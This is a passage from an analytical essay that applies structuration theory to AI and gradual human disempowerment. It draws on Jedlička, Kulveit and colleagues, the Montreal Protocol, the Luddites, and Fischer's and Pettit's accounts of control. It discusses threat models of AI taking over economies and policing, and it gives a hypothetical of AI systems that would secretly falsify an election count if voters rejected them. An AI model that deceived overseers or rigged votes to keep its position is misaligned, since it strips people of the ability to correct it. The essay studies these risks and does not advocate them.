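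Beta is only one firm, and Orlikowski picked the projects to cover every stage of the work, so her study can't show how often software has these effects. It does show in detail how people came to sustain a system that restricted them, and that some changed it. The evidence for the trained incapacity is weaker, because consultants described its beginnings but eight months was too short to find out whether they lost the ability to resist.

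### What people inherit

The sociologist Margaret Archer criticised structuration theory from 1982 onwards. In *Realist Social Theory*, Archer (1995) proposes a rival approach that aims to study how structure and agency interact without merging them. *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation*, a review of a later book of hers, summarises her complaint: Giddens erases the distinction between the two, so nobody can investigate how each affects the other.

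Her alternative depends on time. Dyke (2014), in *Towards a Sociology of Learning*, gives its two basic propositions: a structure exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure comes after them. The irregular verbs the dinner guest uses are older than anyone alive. *Social world as morphogenesis (2012)* explains that people grow up within norms, language communities and relations of power that already exist. A researcher can therefore study what people inherited, then what they did with it, and then what they left to others.

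Robert Archer (1999), another sociologist, objects that structuration theory overstates people's freedom by presenting structure as more enabling than constraining and as open to change at any moment. Even if we know that people can always act otherwise, we still don't know whether they could change a structure this year or would need three generations.

Margaret Archer's best-known illustration is a literacy campaign modelled on Cuba's. Every literate person teaches one other person to read each year, and the government's target is 95% literacy. The number of readers doubles every year, so a society that starts at 25% reaches 50% after one year and meets the target after two. One that starts at 5% goes to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and needs a fifth year to meet the target.

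The first column of results below is for Archer's policy. The other two show what would happen if people made more or less effort.

| Literate at the start | Each reader teaches one person a year | Each reader teaches two | Only half the readers teach, one person each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 15% | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 3 years | 8 years |

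In the first column, people in all three societies want the same thing and work equally hard for it. They take different amounts of time because earlier generations left them with different numbers of readers. Effort also matters, but its effect depends on the starting point. Teaching two people instead of one saves two years where 5% can read, but less than a year where 25% can.

The example leaves out births, deaths and pupils who give up. It also differs from Cuba's actual history, since about three-quarters of Cubans could read before the 1961 campaign. But it shows that a government with a policy that works and the support of everyone involved may still have to wait years for the result.

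Giddens has a good answer to part of this objection. The 5% consists of what living people can do, not something left over from the past that acts separately from them. If they all forgot how to read tomorrow, the campaign would have no teachers. His loop also has an order in time, since consequences later become conditions. And he says outright that structures can extend beyond any individual's control. So it is unfair to say his theory has no place for what people inherit.

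Archer's approach is still more useful than Giddens's for planning a change. Both recognize that people in the society with 5% literacy can learn to read, but Archer's also gives an official there a reason to count the readers first, because their number affects how long the change will take. People need to know this if they want to correct an outcome before it does serious harm.

### Ideas and things

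The historian William Sewell (1992), in *A Theory of Structure*, defends Giddens's main idea. He thinks the best social historians of the previous 25 years had already been using it in practice, by showing how people formed by a culture could improvise in ways that changed it. But he finds a contradiction in Giddens's definition of structure, because Giddens says that structure exists only in people's memories and actions, and also that it includes resources. A rule of grammar can exist that way, but a resource such as a factory can't, because it is made of bricks and stands in a particular place.

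Sewell therefore redefines structure as a combination of schemas and resources. Schemas are the procedures and assumptions people can carry from one situation to another. English speakers add "-ed" to new verbs, for instance, so they could say "googled" soon after Google appeared. Resources are the actual things and human abilities that give people power.

Schemas and resources depend on each other. Among the Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast, a chief who gave away blankets at a ceremonial feast gained prestige and allies, so the customs of the feast made blankets a source of power as well as warmth. Resources also shape schemas, as when workers learn what an employer may demand of them from a factory's gate, its time clock and the layout of its assembly line. Sewell argues that people eventually abandon schemas that bring them no resources, and that resources decay when nobody has a schema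 for using them.

The history of Cornish supports the revision. The last people to grow up speaking it as their everyday language had died by about 1800, leaving no such speakers to pass it on to children. In the twentieth century, enthusiasts rebuilt the language, partly from medieval plays, and some families now speak it at home. The manuscripts had preserved something that no living person remembered, but Cornish returned only because people chose to learn it.

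The mutual support between schemas and resources can seem to rule out change. Sewell finds this implication in the work of Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist who studied the Kabyle people of Algeria. Bourdieu described how the Kabyle learn distinctions, such as that between male and female, from the layout of houses they arranged according to those same distinctions. Sewell objects that the Kabyle produced an anticolonial revolution shortly after Bourdieu went home. Algeria's war of independence in fact began in 1954, before Bourdieu arrived, which strengthens the objection because the society was already at war when he studied it.

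### Changing what everyone sustains

More than a billion people speak English and none of them directs it, just as no furniture maker directed the automated economy. But structuration theory also gives constructivists a reason for hope. If a structure continues only because people keep reproducing it, people can change it by acting differently, although usually enough of them have to do so at about the same time. A pupil who writes "thru" in an examination loses marks without changing the standard spelling, but an examination board could accept the new spelling for every pupil at once.

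Turkey's government made a far more drastic change when it replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet by a law of 1 November 1928. Publishers had to print new books in the new letters from January. The government controlled the schools and could punish newspapers that refused to switch. Low literacy, which would have slowed a campaign like the one in Archer's example, also made this reform easier. Only about one person in ten could read, so few people had to unlearn the old script.

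People can change a structure that depends on them, but a few well-placed people may make most of the changes, and the rest may have little say. Turkey's alphabet reform, for example, could succeed without the agreement of people who read the old script.

### When AI systems carry out the routine

At the dinner table, people learn English from one another. AI systems now write a good deal of English too, and people learn from what they read. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the word "delves" became many times more common in the abstracts of biomedical papers, largely because researchers were using such systems to write them. Developers also train new models on text that older models helped to produce, so some English passes from one model to another without a person having written it.

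In Orlikowski's theory, these systems would count as resources. She wrote that technology has no effect until people take it up and give it meaning. That was true of Beta's programs, which did nothing until a consultant typed something in, and it is true of a chatbot that drafts a letter for a clerk to check. Her claim fits less well with the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested. People could have switched them off, but nobody had to approve each price, so if the agents had been selling real goods, they would have kept prices high even when no shopkeeper was watching.

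It is harder to say whether such systems are agents. They clearly make a difference, which is part of Giddens's test, but the test also requires that an agent could have acted otherwise. Giving different answers to the same question is not enough to show this, since a roulette wheel can also stop at different numbers. Giddens meant that people keep track of what they are doing and can usually explain it if asked. The pricing agents' written worries about price wars had a small effect on their prices, which is modest evidence of something like acting on a reason.

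Giddens wrote that the "coded programmes" in nature are a long way from human skill. But he was comparing people with natural things that reproduce themselves, so the remark doesn't settle how he would have classified a language model.

Margaret Archer's standard is more demanding than Giddens's. She stressed reflexivity, people's ability to consider themselves in relation to their social circumstances. Late in her career she turned to AI and what it might mean for personhood, which she discusses in the interview *Contributions to Realist Social Theory*. On a generous reading, an AI system could meet Giddens's test without caring about its own position in the way Archer thought people do.

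In Sewell's terms, a dictionary is a resource that contains schemas, but a reader has to apply them. A language model also contains something like schemas, and it can apply them to a situation that nobody has described before. So it resembles a resource that can carry out a routine without a person. In Giddens's original theory, it is probably neither an agent nor a resource, because Giddens assumed that only people put the rules of social life into practice.

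Which people the routine still depends on matters more for the question of control. Suppose the call centre replaces its staff with an AI system. The managers no longer need anyone to read the script, so the staff lose the influence they had from being needed. Customers can still hang up, and the managers now depend on the company that supplies the system, which can raise its price or withdraw the model. The dialectic of control continues, but with fewer and mostly different people. How much this weakens people's influence over institutions in general depends on how much those institutions need them for other things.

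The change also affects what people know. Giddens claims that ordinary people can learn about any mechanism by which a society reproduces itself and use that knowledge when they act. They often learn by taking part. Someone who has answered calls for ten years can hear when a polite customer is about to cancel, and may know that half the complaints come from one badly worded letter. A firm that automates the calls could lose this knowledge within a few years, as Orlikowski feared would happen at Beta.

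In some respects an automated system is easier to study than a person. The firm can keep every word the system produces, and it can repeat a call with one detail changed to see whether the answer changes, which it can't do with an employee who remembers the first call. But somebody has to read the records and know what a good answer would have been. The firm could preserve that skill by keeping a few people on calls, although its costs would then be slightly higher than those of a rival that kept nobody.

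## How societies correct unwanted results, and what could stop them

A call centre with no people answering the phones may be slow to learn that its AI system misleads customers. But customers can complain, reporters can collect their stories, and a regulator can fine the firm. Many people who doubt that AI will escape human direction are counting on responses like these. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment largely leave out such responses. This argument is currently the strongest form of the constructivist reply.

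Jedlička examines two forecasts. One is by Kulveit and colleagues. In the other, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, to build up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both forecasts include only feedback that makes the risk worse. For example, profits from AI pay for lobbying that allows more AI. Engineers call this positive feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off as the room warms up. If layoffs provoked strikes and the strikes slowed further layoffs, that would also be negative feedback.

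### What the forecasts leave out

Jedlička begins with the idea that people respond to what they believe about a technology, and that their response can change what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Likewise, the public may blame AI for layoffs that followed a company's bad business decisions, so a backlash could arrive before AI has done much harm.

Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. Marx's predictions gave workers' movements a cause and their opponents something to fight. Jedlička can imagine a conflict over AI between a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI companies, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. He notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

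Institutions also lead countries to develop differently. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by fixing a standard distance between the rails, and later builders had to follow it. Early decisions about who may download a model, or what it may output, could last in the same way. The European Union has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

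His last group of mechanisms is psychological. He cites an experiment in which children became strongly attached to robots that couldn't speak within days of meeting them. People who grow up with such companions may defend them. Others may feel that AI is taking away their freedom to choose, and may try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička combines these ideas in the term "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a supposed threshold at which machine intelligence starts to advance very rapidly and transforms society. A social singularity is a break in social life that people cause because they expect that threshold. Protests and delayed bills don't count unless they are strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. Such a break could come before the technology and even prevent it, which would make the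 forecast self-defeating, as Merton thought Marx's partly was.

However, several of these mechanisms would strengthen AI's position. People who are attached to AI will defend it, early decisions become hard to undo, and the loyalists may have more money than the radicals. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can entrench those in power for decades. He also warns of survivorship bias, noting that past societies often escaped technological traps but that people may not escape this one. His paper makes a smooth slide into disempowerment look unlikely, but a society could still end up disempowered after fighting bitterly over AI.

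### The ozone layer

To see where resistance might fail, it helps to separate what people have to do:

1. Notice that something is going wrong.
2. Attribute it to a cause they could change.
3. Organise enough people to press for the change.
4. Decide on a rule, through a body with the authority to make one.
5. Enforce the rule against those who would gain by breaking it.

Chemists identified the threat CFCs posed to the ozone layer before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the United States banned most sprays containing CFCs in 1978, but manufacturers went on using the gases in refrigerators, foam and other products.

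In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone over their station at Halley Bay. Governments had just agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut production. The chemical industry was still resisting. DuPont, a leading producer, told Congress in 1987 that no imminent crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". The word "unilateral" mattered because a purely American rule would have helped DuPont's foreign competitors. American industry had by then announced its support for international controls. In September 1987, 28 months after the Antarctic report, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

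The protocol first froze production and consumption of the main CFCs in richer countries at 1986 levels and scheduled deep cuts. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it, requiring richer countries to phase out these gases by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The protocol also restricted trade in the gases with countries that hadn't joined. Those countries risked losing both suppliers and customers, whereas outsiders in the game with 100 firms gained most from an agreement. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

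Some producers still broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that someone had been making CFC-11, one of the banned gases, since about 2012. Air samples pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government reported closing illegal factories, and emissions from the region fell back. The known Chinese emissions explained only part of the worldwide rise, and the rest may have come from regions with no monitoring station downwind.

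Global emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since the 1980s, according to Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer*. The UN's environment agency, UNEP, estimates that the Montreal Protocol will bring health benefits worth US$1.8 trillion between 1987 and 2060. But the damage lasts much longer than it took to agree on the protocol. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which covers new research, warns that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

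To correct an unwanted result, people also have to keep monitoring it. The US agency NOAA (2026) reported that this year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, although the 2025 hole had been small. Unusually strong winds circling the pole enlarged it, but it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000. Someone who looked at only one year could conclude that the treaty had failed or that its work was done. Yet Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

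The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that people can correct a harm nobody intended, even when it takes every major country. But the case was unusually favourable. Chemists could name the gases, a fairly small number of companies made them, and those companies could sell substitutes. Most importantly, people kept all their means of correcting the problem while it got worse, because a thinner ozone layer did not make it harder to vote, strike or choose what to buy.

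### The machine breakers

The English textile workers known as Luddites, who destroyed machinery mainly in 1811 and 1812, easily recognized the harm, and many were careful to identify its cause. In Nottinghamshire, they broke the stocking frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods, and often spared other employers' frames. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work.

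Trade unions were illegal, so the Luddites organised in secret. They failed at the step of deciding, because few of them could vote. The stocking knitters also tried lawful means, and in 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. That year Parliament also made breaking a frame punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled counties, and in January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York. By 1817 about a third of Yorkshire's cloth finishers had no work.

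Jedlička uses the Luddites to show that disruptive technology tends to provoke organised resistance, but accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The Swing riots, which farm labourers began in 1830, had a somewhat longer effect. The courts had 19 rioters hanged and sent almost 500 to Australia, but farmers in parts of southern England were slow to bring back the threshing machines that the rioters had smashed. Labour was cheap there, so farmers lost little by doing without the machines. As with Dafoe's adopters and abstainers, the outcome depended partly on how large an advantage the technology gave.

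The case of Britain's handloom cotton weavers is more worrying. There were about 240,000 of them in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850. A committee of MPs supported regulating their wages in 1835, but the Commons refused. Over the same decades, factory workers won limits on working hours, first for children and then for women, and inspectors to enforce them. Reformers shocked by the treatment of children helped them. Factory workers could also stop a mill by walking out, whereas weavers who stopped work at home sent more orders to the mills. Kulveit and colleagues fear, in effect, that AI would put nearly everyone in the weavers' position.

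### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from reliably. This is partly because people act deliberately to secure it, for example by voting, boycotting and striking, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. The second influence is easy to miss because every society has had it.

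Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because someone pays them, and the customer can pay because someone else pays the customer to work. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too. Expecting this change could also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon write contracts has little reason to study contract law, and a law firm that thinks the same has little reason to train her, so people become easier to replace.

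People might grow richer for a long time through investments or government payments while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some households can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

Culture has depended on people to adopt beliefs and customs and pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and transmit ideas as well. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a volatile, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models, including other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but it persisted partly because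 models could easily reproduce it. People slowly learned to recognise spam, but faster cultural change would give them less time to learn to recognise new kinds of manipulation.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants productive workers, and to share power if it wants a willing army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil and can give their citizens less attention. AI might also do the policing and help the government stop protests before they begin.

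Norway complicates the comparison because it has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains a democracy, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive such revenues. But the Norwegian state still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to run its hospitals and schools, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post that largely agrees with them, puts less weight on taxes than on rulers' need for people to do the work and their worry about rebellion.

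Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why voters might fail to protect workers, and why workers' strikes might fail to protect the vote. Influence passes between the systems whether or not it helps people, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Protecting people in one system can also weaken their position in another. If a government supports everyone whom AI has displaced, they depend on it for their income, and it no longer relies on their taxes. And firms, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to adopt AI, so the pressure acts on all the systems at once.

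Strikes and boycotts could weaken together, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a strike stops output in proportion to the strikers' share of it. Labour receives about 60% of US output, so a strike by half of all workers, measured by pay, would stop about 30%. Consumer spending is about 70% of output, so a boycott of everything by half of all households, measured by spending, would remove about 35% of demand. If labour's share fell to 10% and consumers' share to 20%, the same strike would stop 5% of output and the same boycott would remove 10% of demand. Everyone would still have a vote, but a government that ignored an election result would have less to fear from strikes and boycotts.

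The proportions are only a rough guide to leverage. A few engineers at a power station can halt far more activity than their pay suggests, so some people might keep great leverage long after most had lost it. They might use it to benefit everyone or only themselves.

### Whether resistance arrives in time

Jedlička is somewhat unfair when he says that these forecasts contain no feedback that slows the risk. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss taxes on AI, limits on its use and new democratic procedures. They expect such responses to weaken as they become more necessary. Jedlička is right that they say little about who would resist or how a conflict would go. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about timing, and at some steps the evidence favours one more than the other.

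Surveys show that people worry about AI, particularly about jobs and trust, and Jedlička can point to resistance that began well before any large loss of human influence. But people can worry about AI without noticing that they are losing influence. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only later, before automation is complete. Workers with rising wages may see little reason to protest when protest would be most effective. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that small reductions in human control of armed forces might escape detection until commanders have already ceded authority.

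Job losses from AI look harder to attribute than damage to the ozone layer was, because there is no single cause to ban. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. A bookkeeper may then lose her job to another bookkeeper who uses AI well. She could blame her rival, her employer, the software company or herself, and her rival will probably not join her protest.

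At the third step, people may organise too late, as Winner warned, when they can only ask for compensation. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people might not even be able to insist on compensation, because nobody would need their work. But Jedlička argues that people can organise around a harm they expect. Some already do, through unions, hunger strikes and attempts to spoil companies' training data, though he accepts that these protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

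Even if a large movement formed, officials would still need the skill to write a sensible rule and judge whether firms were obeying it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgement as slow and expensive, delegate more to AI, and so lose the capacity to judge. It concludes that people would eventually be unable to contest decisions. Orlikowski saw signs of the early part of this cycle at Beta, although some consultants there still got the software changed.

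At the last step, differences between countries could help or hinder correction. If one country limits AI and prospers, others can copy it, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues tend to overlook. But they point out that every effective limit sacrifices something valuable, and the more it sacrifices, the more firms will gain by evading it. A country that fell behind its rivals would also come under pressure to drop the limit.

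The ozone treaty came 13 years after the chemists' warning but only 28 months after the measurements in Antarctica, which gives two very different estimates of how long people need to obtain a binding rule. Suppose labour's share of output starts at 60%, falls by a fixed number of percentage points each year, and causes general alarm when it reaches 50%. The table shows what labour's share would be by the time people obtained a binding rule.

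| Yearly fall in labour's share | Share left if a rule takes 28 months | Share left if a rule takes 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 45% | 24% |
| 4 points | 41% | none |
| 6 points | 36% | none |

If people react as quickly as they did to the ozone hole, they keep much of their leverage even when automation is fast, but if they need 13 years, they keep some only when it is slow. They would also lose leverage if the alarm came late. If it came when the share was at 20% and falling by 4 points a year, only about 11% would be left after 28 months. These figures assume a steady fall and treat pay as a measure of influence, so they show how the outcome depends on timing but cannot predict it. Running out of leverage might not amount to losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of regaining influence.

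A sufficiently alarming measurement of AI's influence could prompt people to act, as the ozone hole did. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, which is less convincing, since tax codes grew long and obscure without AI. A more direct test would compare strikes in heavily automated trades with strikes elsewhere. If strikers in automated trades win noticeably less, and win less each year, their leverage is weakening. If they keep winning, the evidence so far favours Jedlička's argument.

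### Binding rules and promises

About 11,500 Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a binding contract that barred studios from requiring a writer to use AI or treating AI output as a writer's work. The studios signed because they still needed scripts. This is early evidence for Jedlička's view that skilled workers can organise in time, and it also supports the view of Kulveit and colleagues that workers have bargaining power because their work is needed. The contract ran only until May 2026, so the writers had to bargain again with whatever leverage they had by then.

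Governments have also made binding rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and firms that break these bans risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. Its requirements for human oversight of systems that screen job applicants take effect later. The furniture makers would have to meet those requirements if they used such systems to sell or hire in Europe. But the Act doesn't limit how many employees a firm can replace or how much of the economy AI can run, so a firm could comply fully and still contribute to the outcome its managers regret.

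A binding rule also doesn't necessarily give citizens more influence. Jedlička cites China's rules on generative AI, along with reports that some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Such rules show that a government can direct AI companies. They also give it more power over what people read, which is the shifted burden Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

Jedlička notes that the United States government has relied more on voluntary measures. The September 2026 appeals for a slowdown were also promises. The episode fits the first half of a social singularity, because people acted on the expectation of a threshold they had not reached. It fits the second half only if the appeals change what the companies build.

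Governments that begin with a general promise can still agree on binding limits later. The Vienna Convention required no cuts in CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did two and a half years later. In between, scientists published measurements that governments found hard to dismiss, and producers accepted controls that would also bind their competitors. Supporters of an AI slowdown have so far obtained neither comparable measurements nor AI developers' acceptance of shared controls.

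## When an outcome nobody chose counts as lost control

People who worry about losing control to AI do not agree on what control is. This makes control harder to measure than the ozone over Halley Bay, which scientists could measure because they agreed on what ozone was. Two visitors to the automated furniture economy might accept every figure about wages, prices and ownership and still disagree about whether anyone had lost control of it.

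They could be using any of five standards:

1. Cause: people's own actions produced the outcome.
2. Intention: someone aimed at it.
3. Fit: the outcome follows people's interests.
4. Power to change: people could get a different outcome if they wanted one.
5. Standby: someone watches the outcome and would step in successfully if it went wrong.

A constructivist who points out that people made every purchase is appealing to cause, while a manager who complains that nobody wanted this economy is appealing to intention. Philosophers have studied ideas close to the other three, but mostly for individuals, so those ideas have to be adapted before they apply to a society.

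### The voter who could not have voted otherwise

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, distinguishes two kinds of control over one's own behaviour. Regulative control requires that a person could have acted differently, while guidance control requires only that they act freely in the ordinary way, even if they had no alternative.

Fischer separates them by imagining a man called Jones in a voting booth, deciding between Gore and Bush. A neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him choose Gore if he is about to choose Bush, and do nothing if he is about to choose Gore. Jones thinks it over and votes for Gore, so the device never acts. He could not have voted for Bush, yet Fischer holds him responsible for his vote because the device played no part in it.

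Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative. He could have leaned towards Bush, which would have set off the device, and then the vote would not have been his own doing. Fischer answers that Jones would have escaped responsibility only by accident, and that an alternative like that is too slight to make him responsible for the vote he actually casts.

Fischer and Ravizza's first definition of guidance control, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), requires that the action come from the agent's own mechanism and that this mechanism respond to reasons at least weakly. Jones's mechanism is his ordinary deliberation. The same deliberation might have led him to choose Bush if he had learned that Gore took bribes and the device had not intervened.

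The comparison is loose, because a society has no brain and its members have conflicting reasons. Still, a society has something like guidance control when its own institutions produce an outcome and would have produced a different one if people's interests had required it. This kind of control is close to fit. A society has something like regulative control, or the power to change, when a different outcome is really open to it.

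The device has a counterpart too. Suppose AI systems run a country's economy well, and every four years the citizens vote, after honest debate, to keep the arrangement. The citizens don't know that the systems would falsify the count if the vote went the other way, which has never happened. Fischer's argument suggests that the citizens are responsible for their choice so far, and that seems right. But someone who fears losing control is worried about the next election, when the citizens may have good reason to vote no. Guidance control is a better standard for judging a past decision than for deciding whether an arrangement is safe to live under.

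### Standing ready

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the idea behind standby while defending economists, who often explain what people do by self-interest. People mostly help friends, return calls and vote without calculating what they will gain, but Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggests that self-interest still has a "virtual" presence in such behaviour. People follow custom until it starts to seriously harm their interests, which alerts them and usually makes them reconsider.

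He compares this to a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it has rolled straight so far, only why it would stay on course if something pushed it. Similarly, people could leave a process to run by itself and still have virtual control over it, if they would notice a serious deviation and could correct it.

Fischer retells a childhood memory of another philosopher, Keith Wyma, that shows what standby control requires. When Wyma was four, he rode a bicycle without training wheels for the first time. His father ran alongside with his arms around him, ready to tighten his grip if the boy swerved, but the boy rode straight. Wyma wondered whether the triumph was really his. His father had standby control of the ride because he was watching, was willing to act and was strong enough to hold the bicycle up. A distracted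 father would have lacked this control, but a distant observer would have seen little difference as long as nothing went wrong.

Standby control also does not protect people if nobody would step in when their interests are harmed. One of Pettit's examples is slavery in the United States. Slaveholders often justified it in religious terms, but their economic interests would have led them to defend it whenever opponents threatened it, which helps to explain why it survived until the Civil War. Anyone who claims that a process is under control in this sense should therefore say who is standing by and what would make them act.

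In a democracy, citizens are supposed to be in control. Pettit (2024) describes them as controlling government directly or indirectly, and actively or by standing ready to intervene. Their power to amend the constitution also gives them some control over what it imposes.

A blog post, *democracy setup and control* (2007), objects to an earlier version of this view. Pettit had argued that people control an assembly chosen by lot because they set it up that way, expecting it to reflect what they wanted. The post replies that people have no influence over the assembly's decisions after setting it up, so they don't control those decisions in the strict sense. The objection applies with more force to AI. One generation could carefully design an automated economy that the next had no means of altering, in which case only the designers would have exercised control. A working amendment procedure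 would meet the objection by giving the next generation a way to step in.

People can affect a process without controlling it. An article on Pettit's theory from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, describes a man who stands in the road and waves his arms. Drivers will probably slow down or swerve, but he can't direct them unless they take him for a police officer. Households in an automated economy might likewise be able to disturb it with complaints and boycotts but not direct it as they want.

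### Five unplanned outcomes

The table applies the standards to five outcomes that nobody planned. "Market prices" means prices in a competitive market under a working government. In the last row, people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks. This is the milder of the two forecasts that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the row's entries hold only if it comes true.

| Outcome | Did people cause it? | Did anyone intend it? | Does it fit people's interests? | Could people change it? | Does anyone stand ready? |
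|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in English vowels | yes | no | yes; speakers still understand each other | hardly | no |
| Market prices | yes | no | largely, for people with money | yes, through taxes, subsidies or price limits | yes, central banks and competition authorities |
| A traffic jam | yes | no | no | drivers can't; road authorities often can | on some motorways |
| Climate change | yes | no | no | partly; much of the warming will last for centuries | scientists watch, but nobody can compel every country |
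| An economy run mostly by AI | yes, at least at first | no | partly; people live well, but growth serves other ends | no | officials might, but without the means |

Human causation is too weak a test of human control, because every outcome passes it. If people build AI systems and hand them the economy, people will have caused whatever follows, even their own ruin, so passing this test can't reassure anyone.

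Intention is too strong a test of control, because none of these outcomes was intended. By this standard, people have lost control of the price of bread and of how they pronounce vowels. The test works better in aviation, because a pilot has an intended flight path and a society has no equivalent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared uses of the phrase "loss of control" for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft's deviation from that path.

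Only the other three standards distinguish the change in vowels, which troubles nobody, from the warming climate. Whether an outcome counts as lost control under these standards depends partly on who counts as "people". A driver can't clear a traffic jam, but the authority that runs the road may be able to prevent the next one. On the M25 around London, variable speed limits have slowed traffic before crowded stretches since 1995, so that fewer drivers have to brake hard. The scientists who monitor the climate for danger have no authority to act on what they see. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

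### Living well without a say

People can have outcomes that fit what they want or the power to change those outcomes, either one without the other. In the milder forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, much of what happens still fits what people want, but they lose the power to change it. Most new economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure and performing calculations that people can't understand, for purposes they don't share. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer "direct economic resources toward their chosen ends".

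Losing control can matter even when outcomes fit what people want. One reason is that adults want to make their own decisions, and would resent parents who still chose their jobs and homes, even if the parents chose well. Another is that the fit might not last. Suppose an AI-run economy serves people well today but has a 2% chance each year of going wrong, after which nobody can repair it. A clumsier economy has a 25% chance each year of going wrong, but when it does, people have a one-in-three chance each year of repairing it.

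| Years from now | Chance that the economy nobody can repair still serves people | Chance that the repairable economy is serving people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 57% |
| 25 | 60% | 57% |
| 50 | 36% | 57% |
| 100 | 13% | 57% |

For 27 years the economy that nobody can repair is the better bet. A whole generation could choose it for good reasons and leave their children with the worse economy. This result depends heavily on the invented yearly risk of 2%. If the risk were 0.1%, the repairable economy would take about 560 years to overtake, and many people would reasonably accept the bargain. So anyone who defends giving up the power to change the economy needs to be extremely confident that the fit will last, and nobody has the experience of an AI-run economy to justify that confidence.

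People can also have the power and fail to use it in time. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which included most of the grounds of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. It could have cut the catch in any year. But through much of the 1980s, government scientists overestimated how many cod were left, while fishermen working close to shore complained that their catches were shrinking. By the time the government banned commercial fishing for northern cod in 1992, the stock had already collapsed. Some 30,000 people lost their work, and the ban formally ended only in 2024.

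In 1980, Canada had the power to change the outcome but wasn't standing by to use it, because its warning system didn't work. Correcting an outcome depends on both, and because Canada didn't notice the decline, it lost most of its power to reverse it.

### Hayek's case for orders nobody designed

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that more planning would often make people worse off, though they may be tempted to try it if so few outcomes meet the standard of intention.

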